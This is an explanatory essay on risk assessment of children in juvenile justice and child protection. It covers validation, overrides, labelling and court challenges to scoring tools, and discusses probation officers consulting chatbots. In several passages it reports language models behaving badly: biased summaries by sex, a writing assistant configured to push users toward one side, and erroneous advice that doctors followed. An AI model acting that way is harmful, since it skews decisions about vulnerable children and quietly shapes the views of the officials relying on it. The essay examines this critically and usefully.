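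Evidence from social-work records is limited and mixed. In 2023 Coston, Anjalie Field and others studied software that processes child-welfare case notes. Its accuracy at picking out people's names varied by race, but they found little evidence that using the notes made a risk model more racially biased. That work came before officials began to use chatbots. In a 2025 study of adult social care, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics had language models summarise real case notes from an English council, along with copies in which he had swapped people's sex. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more prominently than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference, so an agency can't assume that one model's result holds for another.

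Tests of this kind check only for equal meaning, that is, whether a model treats the same facts differently because of a name or a pronoun. They don't show which of the two answers is closer to the truth. A model could pass and still give heavy weight to arrests, suspensions and a postcode, which would reproduce the pattern that Tolan and colleagues found in Catalonia. Finding out whether a model predicts equally well and makes its mistakes evenly across groups requires comparing its answers about real children with what those children later did.

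### Consultations that leave no data

ProPublica could compare error rates in Broward County because every defendant it studied had a COMPAS score on record. To do the same for informal chatbot consultations, a researcher would need each officer's prompt, the model's answer, the child's race and sex, the officer's decision, and a record of whether the child reoffended. To measure disparate impact, the researcher would also need to know how officers treated similar children before they had a chatbot. In the Victorian child protection case, the department's logs showed only that an employee had opened the ChatGPT website.

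Suppose an officer kept a full record. After a year or two, she might have answers about 20 Black and 20 white children who had not reoffended. If the true false-positive rates were 33 and 11 per cent, as in the worked example, her estimate of the gap would have a margin of error of about 25 points either way, so she could not tell a serious disparity from chance. Formal research can have the same problem. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) uses records of 4,652 young people in Catalonia, but reliable statements about fairness were nearly impossible for small groups in the test data.

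A department could pool all its officers' records, but the officers would have asked different questions, given different facts and perhaps used different models. The pooled records would also leave out children nobody asked about. If officers consult a chatbot more often about Black boys who worry them than about white boys with similar files, the disparity begins before the model answers. An agency that requires a form for every child can find the children staff skipped by comparing its assessments with its caseload, but a department whose staff consult chatbots on their own phones can't do this because it has no list of those consultations.

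## How adults act on the answer

A score affects a child only when an adult acts on it. An officer may skip the form, a judge may decide before seeing the result, or a supervisor may approve a stricter recommendation than the score supports. Child Trends' *Beyond the Black Box*, a project on juvenile court judges, notes that most research tests the accuracy and fairness of risk assessment instruments and often overlooks how officials use them.

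### Six probation offices

The most detailed evidence comes from six juvenile probation offices, some in Louisiana that adopted the SAVRY and others in Pennsylvania that adopted the YLS/CMI. Gina Vincent and three co-authors published the results in 2016, and Palo Alto University's *Risk Assessment Protocol Crucial to Success of Juvenile Probationers* summarises them. The researchers compared 1,694 young people handled before and after adoption, matching the two groups on their histories. They also trained the officers and helped each office write policies that tied its recommendations to the risk level.

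The clearest change was in supervision. All but one of the offices where the researchers could test it used moderate and maximum supervision less and minimum supervision more. High-risk young people generally received one to three more services than low-risk ones. New petitions did not increase in any office and fell in one.

Results for placement outside the home were less consistent. According to *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019), a review that includes this study, placements fell at two offices, stayed about the same at three and rose at one. At the two offices where they fell, the share of young people placed dropped from 46 to 47 per cent to between 31 and 33 per cent. At the office where they rose, the share went from 8 to 21 per cent, still below the national average. An office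 that seldom removes children from home has few unnecessary placements to cut, and a form may draw its attention to high scorers whom it used to leave at home.

The rise also involved few children. The MacArthur Foundation's *Can Risk Assessment Improve Juvenile Justice Practices?* (2011), a brief on early results from the same project, describes an office that placed 25 young people from a sample taken before it adopted risk assessment and 22 from a sample taken after. The placement rate doubled from 10 to 20 per cent because the second sample was much smaller.

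The offices differed for several practical reasons. One office assessed only 42 per cent of the young people it should have, while others assessed all of them. Placements were more likely to fall where completion rates were high. Another office filled in the form after disposition, when the judge had already decided, and none of its outcomes changed. This is probably the office in the MacArthur brief whose judges did not support the form, so officers could not use it in their recommendations.

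A third office began scoring children before its officers had learned to use the scores. It placed almost 40 per cent of both its moderate-risk and its high-risk young people. After the office gave officers further training and adopted a policy on how to act on the scores, it placed 39 per cent of those rated high, 21 per cent of those rated moderate and 15 per cent of those rated low. The scores affected placements only after these changes.

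The forms also led officers to expect less reoffending. Before adoption, officers expected 45 to 50 per cent of the young people on their caseloads to reoffend. Afterwards they expected 30 per cent. Officers in an office without a form did not significantly change their estimates. The lower estimates may have been one of the forms' most useful effects, because an officer who expects half of her caseload to reoffend will see danger in many ordinary teenagers.

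Vincent, Drawbridge and Perrault (2021), in *Long-Term Impact and Cost-Effectiveness of Risk-Needs Assessment*, returned to five of the offices seven years after they adopted their forms. All five still used them, and nearly all handled more cases informally and imposed fewer severe dispositions. Placements fell significantly only in the offices that had implemented the form well in the first year. American incarceration rates were falling over the same period, so some of the change might have happened anyway. These offices also had researchers to train their staff and write policies with them, and a county that only buys a form should expect smaller changes.

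### Detention and placement elsewhere

Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies covering about 1.4 million people, 13 of them on adolescents. When agencies used a risk assessment form, the odds that they would detain or place someone were 0.63 times what they were without one. An agency that would otherwise have placed 40 per cent of children would, at those odds, place about 30 per cent.

This estimate is weak. Only one study assigned people at random, and most compared an agency before and after it adopted a form. Several agencies introduced alternatives to detention at the same time. After the reviewers removed the studies with a serious risk of bias, the reduction was no longer statistically significant. They rated the strength of the evidence that forms reduce placements as low. Vincent co-wrote the review and two of the studies in it, though the other reviewers rated those two.

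The results are easier to interpret by risk level than as an average. Six studies reported placements separately for each level. In five of them, fewer low-risk people went to custody after the agency adopted a form. Results for high-risk people were mixed, and placements rose in two studies. A form can therefore help a low-scoring child stay at home, but it can also give an official a reason to lock up a high-scoring one.

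Some early gains also faded. In Kentucky, a form for adult defendants raised release rates by 4 per cent at first, but judges gradually returned to their earlier practices. In Florida, after an adolescent allegedly murdered a British tourist in a widely reported case, courts broadened the grounds for detention and apparently changed the criteria on their form to match. Reformers had introduced the form to reduce detention, but it then made detention harder to reduce. UMass Chan Medical School suggests that studies may find no effect on racial disparities because judges do not receive the scores or do not use them.

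### Overrides in Nebraska

Nebraska's probation officers complete a short form when police want to detain a child. A violent felony scores 12 points, which is enough on its own for secure detention. A violent misdemeanour scores 4, and a child with fewer than 5 points goes home without restrictions. Dean could be locked up that night if an officer classed his punch and the stolen phone as a violent felony, but he would go home if she classed the incident as a violent misdemeanour and scored nothing else.

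Hamilton, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Nebraska Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (RAI) Validation Study*, held focus groups with the people who use the form. Officers were unsure which offences counted as violent felonies. One described two young people from the same stolen car whom two colleagues had scored differently, one for a violent felony and the other for an ordinary felony. Another said that police sometimes asked how to change the citation "to get a different outcome". The form also allows one point for any other aggravating factor, which an officer said was available "if I need that one point for whatever I want". In such cases, people can change the score to get the result they want, and the record shows no override.

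Officers can also depart from the result openly, with a supervisor's approval. Hamilton and colleagues compared the form's risk level with the officer's recommendation in 5,604 intakes between July 2019 and June 2024:

| Risk level from the score | Officer recommended release | Officer recommended release with conditions | Officer recommended detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 28% | 21% |
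| Moderate | 4% | 60% | 36% |
| High | 1% | 11% | 88% |

The form was meant to send low-risk children home without restrictions, but officers recommended detention for one in five of them. The study records upward overrides in 33 per cent of cases and downward overrides in 7 per cent, a total of 40 per cent. The table implies a total of about 32 per cent, so the exact rate is uncertain. Either total is at least three times the 10 per cent that Hamilton and colleagues treat as the limit of good practice. The rate of upward overrides ranged from 12 per cent in one probation district to 65 per cent in another.

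Many of these overrides had little to do with the officer's view of the child's risk. Police had brought in 41 per cent of the children on a warrant, and officers said that some judges expected them to detain any child with one. Sometimes a parent was the victim and would not be safe with the child at home. Shelters had no beds, or refused children with gun charges. Officers had to hold runaways from other states, even those with no charges, until their parents arrived. Officers also overrode scores downwards for similar reasons, for example when nobody could drive a child to the placement that the form recommended.

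The officers also had good reason to distrust the form. Among children released within 72 hours, its AUC was 0.43 for missing a court date and 0.47 for a new intake on a fresh offence, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers recalculated the points for the same items from Nebraska's own records and added age and sex. On cases held back for testing, the AUCs were 0.63 and 0.67. For predicting a new offence, a violent felony now carried the same weight as an ordinary misdemeanour, whereas the old form had given it six times as many points.

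Hamilton and colleagues conclude that overrides made a poor prediction slightly worse, but their evidence shows only that the form did less badly on the cases officers overrode. Among released children, the form's AUC was 0.52 to 0.53 when officers had overridden the score and 0.40 to 0.44 when they had accepted it. Finding out whether the officers did better or worse than the form would require comparing their own recommendations with what the children later did. The same problem weakens the finding that overrides led officers to overstate the risk of Black children in particular.

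### Overrides elsewhere

In *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023) studied 597 young people in a metropolitan region of Québec. Staff overrode the form's risk level in 32.5 per cent of cases and raised it in 30.3 per cent, although the manual reserves overrides for rare circumstances. The overrides did not make the predictions more accurate, and earlier studies cited in the paper found that overrides reduced accuracy.

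Staff were more likely to raise the risk level of young people who scored higher on criminal history, friends, personality and attitudes, all of which the form had already counted. If an officer scores Dean for his friends with police records and then raises his level because those friends worry her, she has counted the same fact twice.

*Exceptions to the Rule?*, a study of overrides in youth detention, found that seriousness of offence, prior record, age and a history of running away all helped predict which scores staff overrode. Staff were also less likely to override a score to give a Black child a milder outcome. R Street Institute's *Why the 'Culture' of Juvenile Justice Needs to Change* cites a 2018 investigation of California counties where officers recommended detention after the risk assessment form had indicated release. Four counties had override rates of 60 per cent or more.

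### Screening calls in Allegheny County

The best evidence in favour of human discretion comes from child protection. Since 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool bases the score on the child's estimated chance of entering foster care within two years, which it calculates from the county's records on the family. A screener considers the score and what the caller has said, then decides whether the county should investigate. The county investigates reports with the highest scores unless a supervisor approves an exception.

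For a time, a technical fault fed wrong values into the tool, and some screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and checked how screeners had responded to the wrong ones. Screeners were using the tool, since their decisions had changed after the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

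In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined four years of screening decisions. If the county had followed the tool alone, its investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for those about white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. Screeners said in interviews that they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses. The results on accuracy were more mixed, and the smaller gap does not prove that each decision was right.

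Interviews by Anna Kawakami and colleagues, which Zhang and Coston cite, help explain why staff depart from the tool. Staff were deciding whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted foster care over two years. Pressure from the organisation also affected how much staff relied on the tool.

### Whether discretion helps or harms

Supporters of overrides argue that no form covers everything. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, a study of Ohio's form, notes that having an override process is an admission of this. Opponents reply that officers use overrides far more often than unusual facts could justify, and mostly in one direction. The findings from Québec and Allegheny fit both arguments, because staff in the two places were in different positions.

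Allegheny's screeners had information the tool lacked, above all the caller's account of what had happened to the child. They could also see family records that might show a score was wrong. A Québec officer who raised a YLS/CMI level had usually supplied the answers it was based on, so she had less to add. An override should therefore help most when the adult can name a fact that the score leaves out, such as a threat Dean made yesterday. It is less likely to help when the adult has only a general unease about facts already on the form.

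Officials also face unequal consequences for their mistakes. If an officer sends a boy home and he hurts someone, newspapers may name them both. If she detains a boy who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody can observe the mistake. Viljoen and colleagues found several studies in which judges and other officials tended to be stricter than the forms. The unequal consequences could explain why officers mostly override the forms upwards, even where they have no special knowledge, and will affect how they use any other source of advice.

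### A "high risk" entry in the file

A rating can keep affecting a child after staff have made the decision it was meant to inform. The next officer may see "high risk" before she meets Dean, and assume he missed an appointment out of defiance rather than because his bus was late. Sociologists call this labelling, and it can make a prediction come true if adults treat a child as an offender and cut him off from school, work or law-abiding friends.

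The direct evidence is mixed. The MacArthur brief reports that most high-risk young people in its study stayed on probation, and concludes that officers did not use the label to send them to placement. The 2016 paper on the same project reports that most offices placed 50 to 75 per cent of them. The two may count placements over different periods, but the higher figure casts doubt on the brief's conclusion. Neither figure isolates the effect of the label, because those young people also had worse records. A comparison of pupils on either side of Wisconsin's cut-off for a dropout warning did separate the label's effect from other differences, and found no sign of a large harm to graduation. However, a dropout warning carries less stigma than a prediction of violence.

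A high rating can raise a child's next score even if nobody's attitude towards the child changes, because the rating may lead a judge to order probation, and forms add points for earlier decisions like that. On Nebraska's form, if Dean threw another punch and it counted as a violent misdemeanour, he would score 4 points and go home without restrictions. If he had been on probation for less than six months, he would score 3 more points and either go home with conditions or go to an alternative to detention.

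A rating on a form has a date and a list of items, so another officer can see that it is old and rescore it from "high" to "moderate". A sentence such as "Dean shows an escalating pattern of violence" has no date or items to rescore. A colleague may copy it into the next report, and a language model asked to summarise the file may repeat it. A later reader would then find the claim in three documents and could easily think three people had agreed on it, when it came from one draft.

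### Deferring to a language model

Officers in Nebraska and Québec often rejected scores, but professionals seem to follow language models more readily. In the Anthropic experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues, which Zhang and Coston cite, expert analysts took the option their AI agent favoured 86 per cent of the time across choices of outcome measure, comparison method, target population and weighting. Because the researchers assigned the agents' preferences at random, the analysts' own opinions can't explain the match. If each choice had been between two equally attractive options, an agent with no influence would have matched the analyst about half the time.

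Deciding whether to detain a boy differs from choosing a statistical method, because analysts can often defend several methods, while an officer has met the child and will answer for the result. But doctors, whose mistakes also matter, have followed wrong advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six diagnostic cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the others, although all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

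Allegheny's screeners did better at resisting wrong scores, perhaps partly because a score comes without reasons. A screener who sees a score of 19 for a family with a clean record has only that number to weigh against what she knows. A language model would explain its answer, and the explanation might overstate the importance of a real fact, such as an earlier report to the hotline. Nobody has established that this is why the results differ, since the two studies involved different people and tasks.

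Writing with a model can also change the writer's view. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant configured to favour one side. Those people argued for that side more often in their texts, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it. Dean's officer may likewise start with no firm opinion of his risk, accept a draft that calls him "increasingly aggressive", and believe it by the time she speaks to the judge.

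### Edits that nobody counts

Hamilton and colleagues could measure overrides because Nebraska records both the form's result and the officer's recommendation. An officer who overrides a score has to say so, and usually has to give a reason. A supervisor can use such records to ask why one district raises 65 per cent of its scores, or whether officers lower scores less often for Black children.

An officer who works from a model's draft has no such moment. She might change "poses a serious risk" to "poses some risk", delete a sentence about Dean's friends and leave everything else. The file contains one document with her name on it, and a reader can't tell whether she agreed with the sentences she kept, failed to notice them or was too tired to rewrite them. In Victoria, a team manager approved the court report containing the passage about the doll, and the approval looked the same as one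 for a careful report.

Agencies could make the changes visible by keeping the first draft and comparing it with the final version, but some tools make this impossible. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported that Draft One, a product that writes police reports from body camera audio, did not save its original drafts. Where both versions exist, someone would have to read them and decide whether the edits made the child look more or less dangerous. Counting changed words would not be enough, because most edits concern style, but a few changed words could turn the account of Dean's punch into an account of a robbery. Comparing drafts also wouldn't reveal which facts the officer left out of her prompt.

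The lack of a record matters more because officials may give prose more weight than scores. Nebraska's judges told Hamilton and colleagues that the written intake summary, which described what the police, the child and the parents had said, was much more helpful than the form. If an officer used a language model to write that summary, a judge who discounted the score, as judges often do, could still unknowingly rely on the model's choice of facts and words.

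## Challenges in court

To contest a prediction about a child, a lawyer has to know that it exists, find out how it was made, and persuade a judge that it is unreliable or unlawful. American children gained a constitutional right to a lawyer in delinquency cases only in 1967, and their rights are weakest at the stage where courts use risk instruments most.

### What a child may demand

In 1964 a neighbour in Arizona complained that Gerald Gault, a fifteen-year-old on probation, had made an obscene phone call. She never came to court, nobody gave his parents formal notice of the charge, and he had no lawyer. The judge sent him to a state institution until he turned 21. An adult would have faced at most a $50 fine or two months in jail. In *In re Gault* (1967) the US Supreme Court held that a child who could be confined must have notice of the charges, a lawyer, the chance to question witnesses,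 and the right to stay silent.

The Court limited these rights to the hearing on whether the child committed the offence, and expressly did not address what happens before that hearing or at disposition. Urquhart and Viljoen reviewed 50 cases from Canada, the United States and elsewhere in which courts had considered the SAVRY or the YLS/CMI. In most of them, the form came up at sentencing or when a judge was deciding whether to treat the young person as an adult. American children have further protection in that last decision, because the Supreme Court held in *Kent v. United States* (1966) that the child's lawyer must be able to see the social records and reports that the judge will consider.

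The rules are much looser at sentencing. *Junk Science at Sentencing* (Sinha, 2021) explains that most American courts do not apply the rules of evidence at this stage, and that the Constitution requires only that information be minimally reliable. Witnesses might not testify at all. The leading case is *Williams v. New York* (1949), an adult murder case in which the judge called the defendant a menace to society, overrode the jury and imposed a death sentence, partly on the basis of a probation report. The Supreme Court allowed this, reasoning that judges need a wide range of information to choose a suitable punishment. A court overturned the conviction in 1963, after Williams had spent sixteen years in prison.

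If Dean denied the robbery, his lawyer could question the classmate about the punch. If Dean admitted it, as most defendants do, the probation report might be the most important document in the case, and his lawyer might have no right to question its author.

### The Washington, D.C. case

Sinha describes the case of T.K., a seventeen-year-old in Washington who pleaded guilty to a felony. He was about to finish high school, several colleges had admitted him, and both the prosecutor and the probation agency supported probation. The day before the hearing, the lawyers received a court-ordered psychological evaluation, which included a violence risk assessment that rated him high risk. The prosecutor and the probation agency withdrew their recommendations and asked the judge to commit him to the city's youth rehabilitation agency, which could have held him in a secure facility for years.

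T.K.'s lawyers asked the judge to exclude the assessment, arguing that the instrument could not reliably predict violence and that the examiner had used it badly. According to Sinha, the examiner had counted the same behaviour under more than one item, as would happen if one school fight were listed under both history of violence and impulsivity. The examiner had also added up the elevated risk factors wrongly, and had rated T.K. high risk when her own ratings supported low or at most moderate risk.

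AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) reports on a workshop where one of the city's public defenders described the challenge. Washington's juvenile court had used the assessment since 2004, but nobody had challenged it until 2018. Most defence lawyers lacked the time or expertise, and most people assumed that researchers had tested it thoroughly. The defence obtained the questions and the instructions for administering them, then looked for the supporting research and found two studies. One was twenty years old, and the other was an unpublished master's thesis that nobody had reviewed.

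AI Now does not name the instrument, but Sinha identifies it as the SAVRY, citing the court's order. The two accounts almost certainly describe the same case. Sinha credits the public defender Rachel Cicurel with the litigation that inspired the article, and Lyon's *To Compute, or Not to Compute* names Cicurel as the lawyer in a case with the same story. Lyon calls the assessment a computer program, which the SAVRY is not.

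The claim about two studies is puzzling because the SAVRY's manual dates from 2002, so a study that was twenty years old in 2018 would be older than the manual. By 2018, researchers in several countries had published tests of the SAVRY. The defence may have meant studies of the assessment as Washington's examiners used it, or of young people like those in Washington. On either reading, the city had gone fourteen years without showing that the assessment worked on its own children. The finding does not mean that the SAVRY had hardly been studied.

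The accounts also differ on what the judge decided. AI Now reports that the judge ruled the assessment inadmissible because it was not sufficiently validated, and Lyon writes that the judge invalidated it. According to Sinha, the judge noted that the federal test for expert evidence does not apply at sentencing. Both could be true, since a judge who is not bound by that test can still refuse to rely on a weak assessment. Sinha cites the order, while AI Now relies on the defence's account, so the claim of a formal exclusion needs some caution. Either way, one trial judge's order does not bind other courts. Lyon only presumes that the boy received probation after all.

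### The test for expert evidence

The defence based its challenge on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a civil case in which the Supreme Court held that a trial judge must check whether scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now sets out this duty, and many states have similar rules. The side offering the evidence must show that it is more likely than not reliable.

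The judge has to ask whether the method works in general and whether the expert applied it properly in this case. For the general question, *Daubert* lists five factors, which a judge can adapt. They could apply as follows to the SAVRY and to a chatbot's opinion of Dean:

| Factor | SAVRY | Chatbot's opinion of Dean |
|---|---|---|
| Can people test the method, and have they? | Yes, in many studies | Only with a fixed model and question; no published test on individual children |
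| Have other experts reviewed and published it? | Yes | Only for other tasks |
| What is its error rate? | Varies widely between studies | Unknown |
| Do standards control how people use it? | A manual and defined items | None; each officer words the question |
| Do specialists in the field accept it? | Widely, though some dispute its use in sentencing | Not for this purpose |

T.K.'s case shows why the second question, about how the expert applied the method, also matters. His lawyers could find the double counting because the examiner had rated separate items. Dean's lawyer could make the same argument about the YLS/CMI. If the officer marked him for both physical aggression and poor frustration tolerance, the lawyer could ask whether she had any evidence for either besides the fights. If a chatbot calls Dean "increasingly volatile", the lawyer cannot tell from that sentence whether it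 counted the punch once or three times.

Sinha proposes extending the Rule 702 test to sentencing, but only for evidence that supports a harsher sentence. A prosecutor would have to justify a high SAVRY rating, while T.K. could offer a low one without the same proof. Sinha defends the imbalance because bad evidence can take years of liberty from a defendant and does no comparable harm to the government. But the rule would let in weak evidence that favoured the defence, and a prosecutor worried about a dangerous boy could reasonably resent that. Sinha concedes that judges have often applied Rule 702 loosely at trial, especially to evidence from prosecutors.

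In August 2025 the federal courts' rule-makers published for comment a draft Rule 707, which would apply the Rule 702 test to machine-generated evidence presented without an expert. Like Rule 702, it would not apply at sentencing. It is also aimed at evidence that a lawyer openly offers as a machine's output, and a probation officer's report is not presented that way.

### Rulings that allow prediction

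The Supreme Court has accepted predictions about children made without a risk assessment instrument. In *Schall v. Martin* (1984) it upheld a New York law that let judges detain a child before the hearing if there was a serious risk that he would commit a crime in the meantime. The lower court had found that nobody could make such predictions reliably. The Supreme Court answered that the law often relies on predictions of criminal conduct, and that an experienced judge can make one from many facts that are hard to list. Detention could last at most seventeen days, which made the law easier to defend.

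The Supreme Court took a similar view in an adult death-penalty case, *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). The prisoner argued that psychiatrists as a class were not competent to predict who would be dangerous, as Heilbrun, Fairfax-Columbo and colleagues recount in *Risk Assessment for Future Offending*. The Court allowed the psychiatrists' testimony and left the other side to expose its weaknesses. In 2000 a federal appeals judge, Emilio Garza, wrote that scientists almost unanimously considered such testimony unreliable, but courts continued to allow it.

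Courts have also allowed scored forms while limiting how judges use them. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), an adult case, the Indiana Supreme Court allowed judges to use the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, the adult form on which the YLS/CMI is based, at sentencing. A judge there may use the score to decide how someone serves a sentence, such as on probation with treatment, but not as a reason to lengthen it. Vincent and colleagues recommend a similar approach for children. An Indiana judge who followed it for Dean could use his 13 points to choose a truancy programme, but not to add six months in custody.

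Pennsylvania law put every young person found delinquent of certain serious sexual offences on a register for life, on the assumption that they were likely to reoffend. In *In re J.B.* (2014), the state's supreme court struck down this requirement for juveniles. It found that the assumption was not generally true of young people and that the state could assess each one separately. The court treated individual assessment as fairer in principle than automatic registration, but it did not test any particular scale.

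The quality of the scale still matters. Sinha criticises the Static-99, a widely used form for men convicted of sexual offences, because its developers worked largely with prisoners in Canada, where the rate of sexual offending is more than double the American rate. The form may therefore overstate how many Americans will reoffend.

These rulings would help an official defend an informal consultation with a chatbot. The official could argue that if a judge may predict from experience, an officer may do so after reading a chatbot's answer. But in *Schall*, the Court assumed that a judge would hear from the child's side, weigh the facts and state reasons. An officer who adopts a chatbot's reasons can state them without having weighed the facts.

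### Accuracy for one group

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), an adult case, the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether assessment tools were accurate for a minority. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, arguing that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners. A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The Court held that the service had broken this duty because it had known for years that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous people and kept using them without checking.

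The Court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. The principle is still useful for children because it makes the agency responsible for checking its tools. Under a similar duty, a Black boy in Nebraska would have to show that officials had good reason to doubt the state's detention form and did nothing, but not that the form was unfair to him.

American constitutional law requires more proof from the person bringing the claim. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), another adult death-penalty case, the Supreme Court assumed for argument's sake that killers of white victims in Georgia were much more likely to be sentenced to death, but it required proof that someone had intentionally discriminated in McCleskey's own case. A constitutional claim based on unequal error rates, such as those ProPublica reported for COMPAS, would face the same difficulty.

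A claim about informal consultations would be even harder. Experiments with names and dialect show that some models treat the same facts differently, but a lawyer would need to show that the model Dean's officer used did so with the facts she gave it. The lawyer could send the same prompt many times, changing only the boy's name, and compare the answers. This would take an afternoon, but it would be possible only if the officer had kept her prompt. An *Ewert* argument would also work only if the agency knew its staff were consulting chatbots, which would give managers a bad incentive not to ask.

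### Secret scoring

The best-known challenge to secrecy in risk assessment is *State v. Loomis* (2016), an adult case from Wisconsin. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges related to a drive-by shooting and received a six-year prison sentence from a judge who mentioned his high-risk COMPAS score. He argued that he could not test the score's accuracy because the company kept its formula secret. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) notes that the Wisconsin Supreme Court refused his request to review the algorithm. The court reasoned that he could check the answers used to produce the score against his own record and questionnaire.

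It did set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain what else supports the sentence. A report containing a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the company does not disclose how the program weighs each factor;
- the scores describe groups, and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend;
- some studies have questioned whether the program rates minority offenders too high;
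- the comparison group is national, and nobody had yet validated the scores for Wisconsin.

With these warnings, a judge knows to be careful but not how much to discount a score. The warnings at least ensure that the judge knows a program produced it.

People have had more success challenging secret scores outside sentencing. AI Now describes a suit by Houston's teachers' union over software that rated teachers on their pupils' test results. The company let the union's expert examine the system only under tight restrictions, and the expert concluded that nobody could interpret it. The union won the right to a trial on whether the school district had denied teachers a fair process. In Arkansas, software that allocated home care to disabled people did not properly account for cerebral palsy or diabetes, which lawyers discovered only by examining its code during litigation.

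The YLS/CMI is easier to inspect than COMPAS, because Dean's lawyer can buy the manual and add up the crosses. A chatbot has no list of items and points, and the billions of numbers its developer could disclose do not explain why the model wrote a particular sentence. A court might therefore learn more about Dean's case by ordering his officer to print a single page with her question and the answer than by ordering the company to disclose everything. His lawyer could then see what the officer had left out, such as the football club, and ask the same model again with it included.

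### School records on a police list

In Pasco County, Florida, the dispute was about where the data came from. The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that the sheriff's office kept a secret list of 420 schoolchildren who it thought might become criminals. It drew them from schools with more than 30,000 pupils. The office combined three sources:

- the school district's early-warning system, which tracked grades, attendance and behaviour so that staff could help struggling pupils;
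- the state's child-welfare database, which police could use to investigate abuse and find missing children;
- its own records of runaways, curfew violations, custody disputes and friendships.

It then labelled each child "on track", "at risk", "off track" or "critical" in sixteen categories. A child could be labelled "at risk" for a single D grade, three absences in a quarter, witnessing violence at home, or having a parent go to prison. A child could therefore move closer to the list because an adult had hurt her. The office told neither the children nor their parents, and the schools superintendent did not know that deputies were using the data this way.

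The sheriff's office answered that the list helped deputies assigned to schools offer mentoring, and gave fishing trips and free clothes as examples. It also said the list identified children at risk of becoming victims. The office's 82-page manual did not mention this purpose. It described the list in five places as a way to find likely offenders, and encouraged school deputies to look for "the seeds of criminal activity". David Kennedy, a criminologist whose work the manual cited, told the newspaper that the link between childhood trauma and crime was extremely weak and that the great majority of the children flagged would never get into serious trouble.

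No court decided whether the list was lawful. Student Privacy Compass' *The Trouble With Pasco County's Predictive Policing Program* argued that it broke both the federal law on student records and the sheriff's contract with the school board. Since *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), families cannot sue under that law and can only complain to the US Department of Education. The department opened an investigation, and the Associated Press (2021) reported that the sheriff and the school board then agreed to end school deputies' access to student data. One analyst from the sheriff's office, who was on the district's threat-assessment team, kept access, and the office could still see records in emergencies.

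The lawsuit concerned a different part of the sheriff's programme, a list of "prolific offenders", many of them under 18, whom a computer ranked by their likelihood of committing crimes. Deputies repeatedly visited these people and their families, looking for reasons to fine them, such as long grass, missing house numbers or unvaccinated pets. Four residents sued in March 2021. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco* records that the judge dismissed their equal-protection claim a year later, because people on the list were not a group that the law specially protects. Their other claims went forward.

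The case settled in December 2024, just before trial. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), written for the law firm that represented the residents, reports that the sheriff's office admitted its visits violated the Constitution in three ways. They went beyond what any member of the public may do at someone's door, interfered with family relationships, and infringed the residents' liberty without due process. The office also agreed never to revive the programme. According to FOX 13 News' *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, it paid $105,000. The office responded that it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe", and pointed out that a court had found its written policies constitutional.

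The settlement binds Pasco's sheriff but sets no precedent for other counties. It also depended on what deputies did at people's homes. If they had used the list only to decide whom to watch, the residents would have had a much weaker case. In a separate case won by Southern Legal Counsel, a Florida legal organisation, a state appeal court ruled that the sheriff's office had unlawfully withheld records about the programme and should have released them with the confidential parts removed.

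A record of a child's trouble can take on a different meaning when it is passed to someone with a different job. A teacher sees a D in maths as a reason to arrange tutoring, but in Pasco it counted as a sign of future crime. Sharing records with police can also undermine the purpose they were collected for, because families who fear the police may stop telling schools and social workers about violence at home.

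Informal consultation can cause the same problem on a small scale. A pupil might write a violent story for an English lesson, her teacher might paste it into a chatbot, and the answer might go to the school's police officer. Her homework would become evidence within minutes, with no agreement between agencies for anyone to find. The chatbot's owner would also have a copy. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that its reviewers may refer conversations to police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The pupil would have no practical way to learn any of this, so publicity, the best remedy in Pasco, is unlikely to help her.

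### Getting hold of the conversation

If Dean's lawyer suspects that a chatbot helped write the probation report, he could ask the officer for the question, the answer, any earlier drafts, the name of the model and the date. *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), an adult case that most juvenile courts also follow, requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused on guilt or punishment. If the officer had asked three times and the chatbot had answered "low", "moderate" and "high", the first two answers would help Dean. A court might find, however, that a probation officer works for the judge and that the prosecutor's duty doesn't cover her notes.

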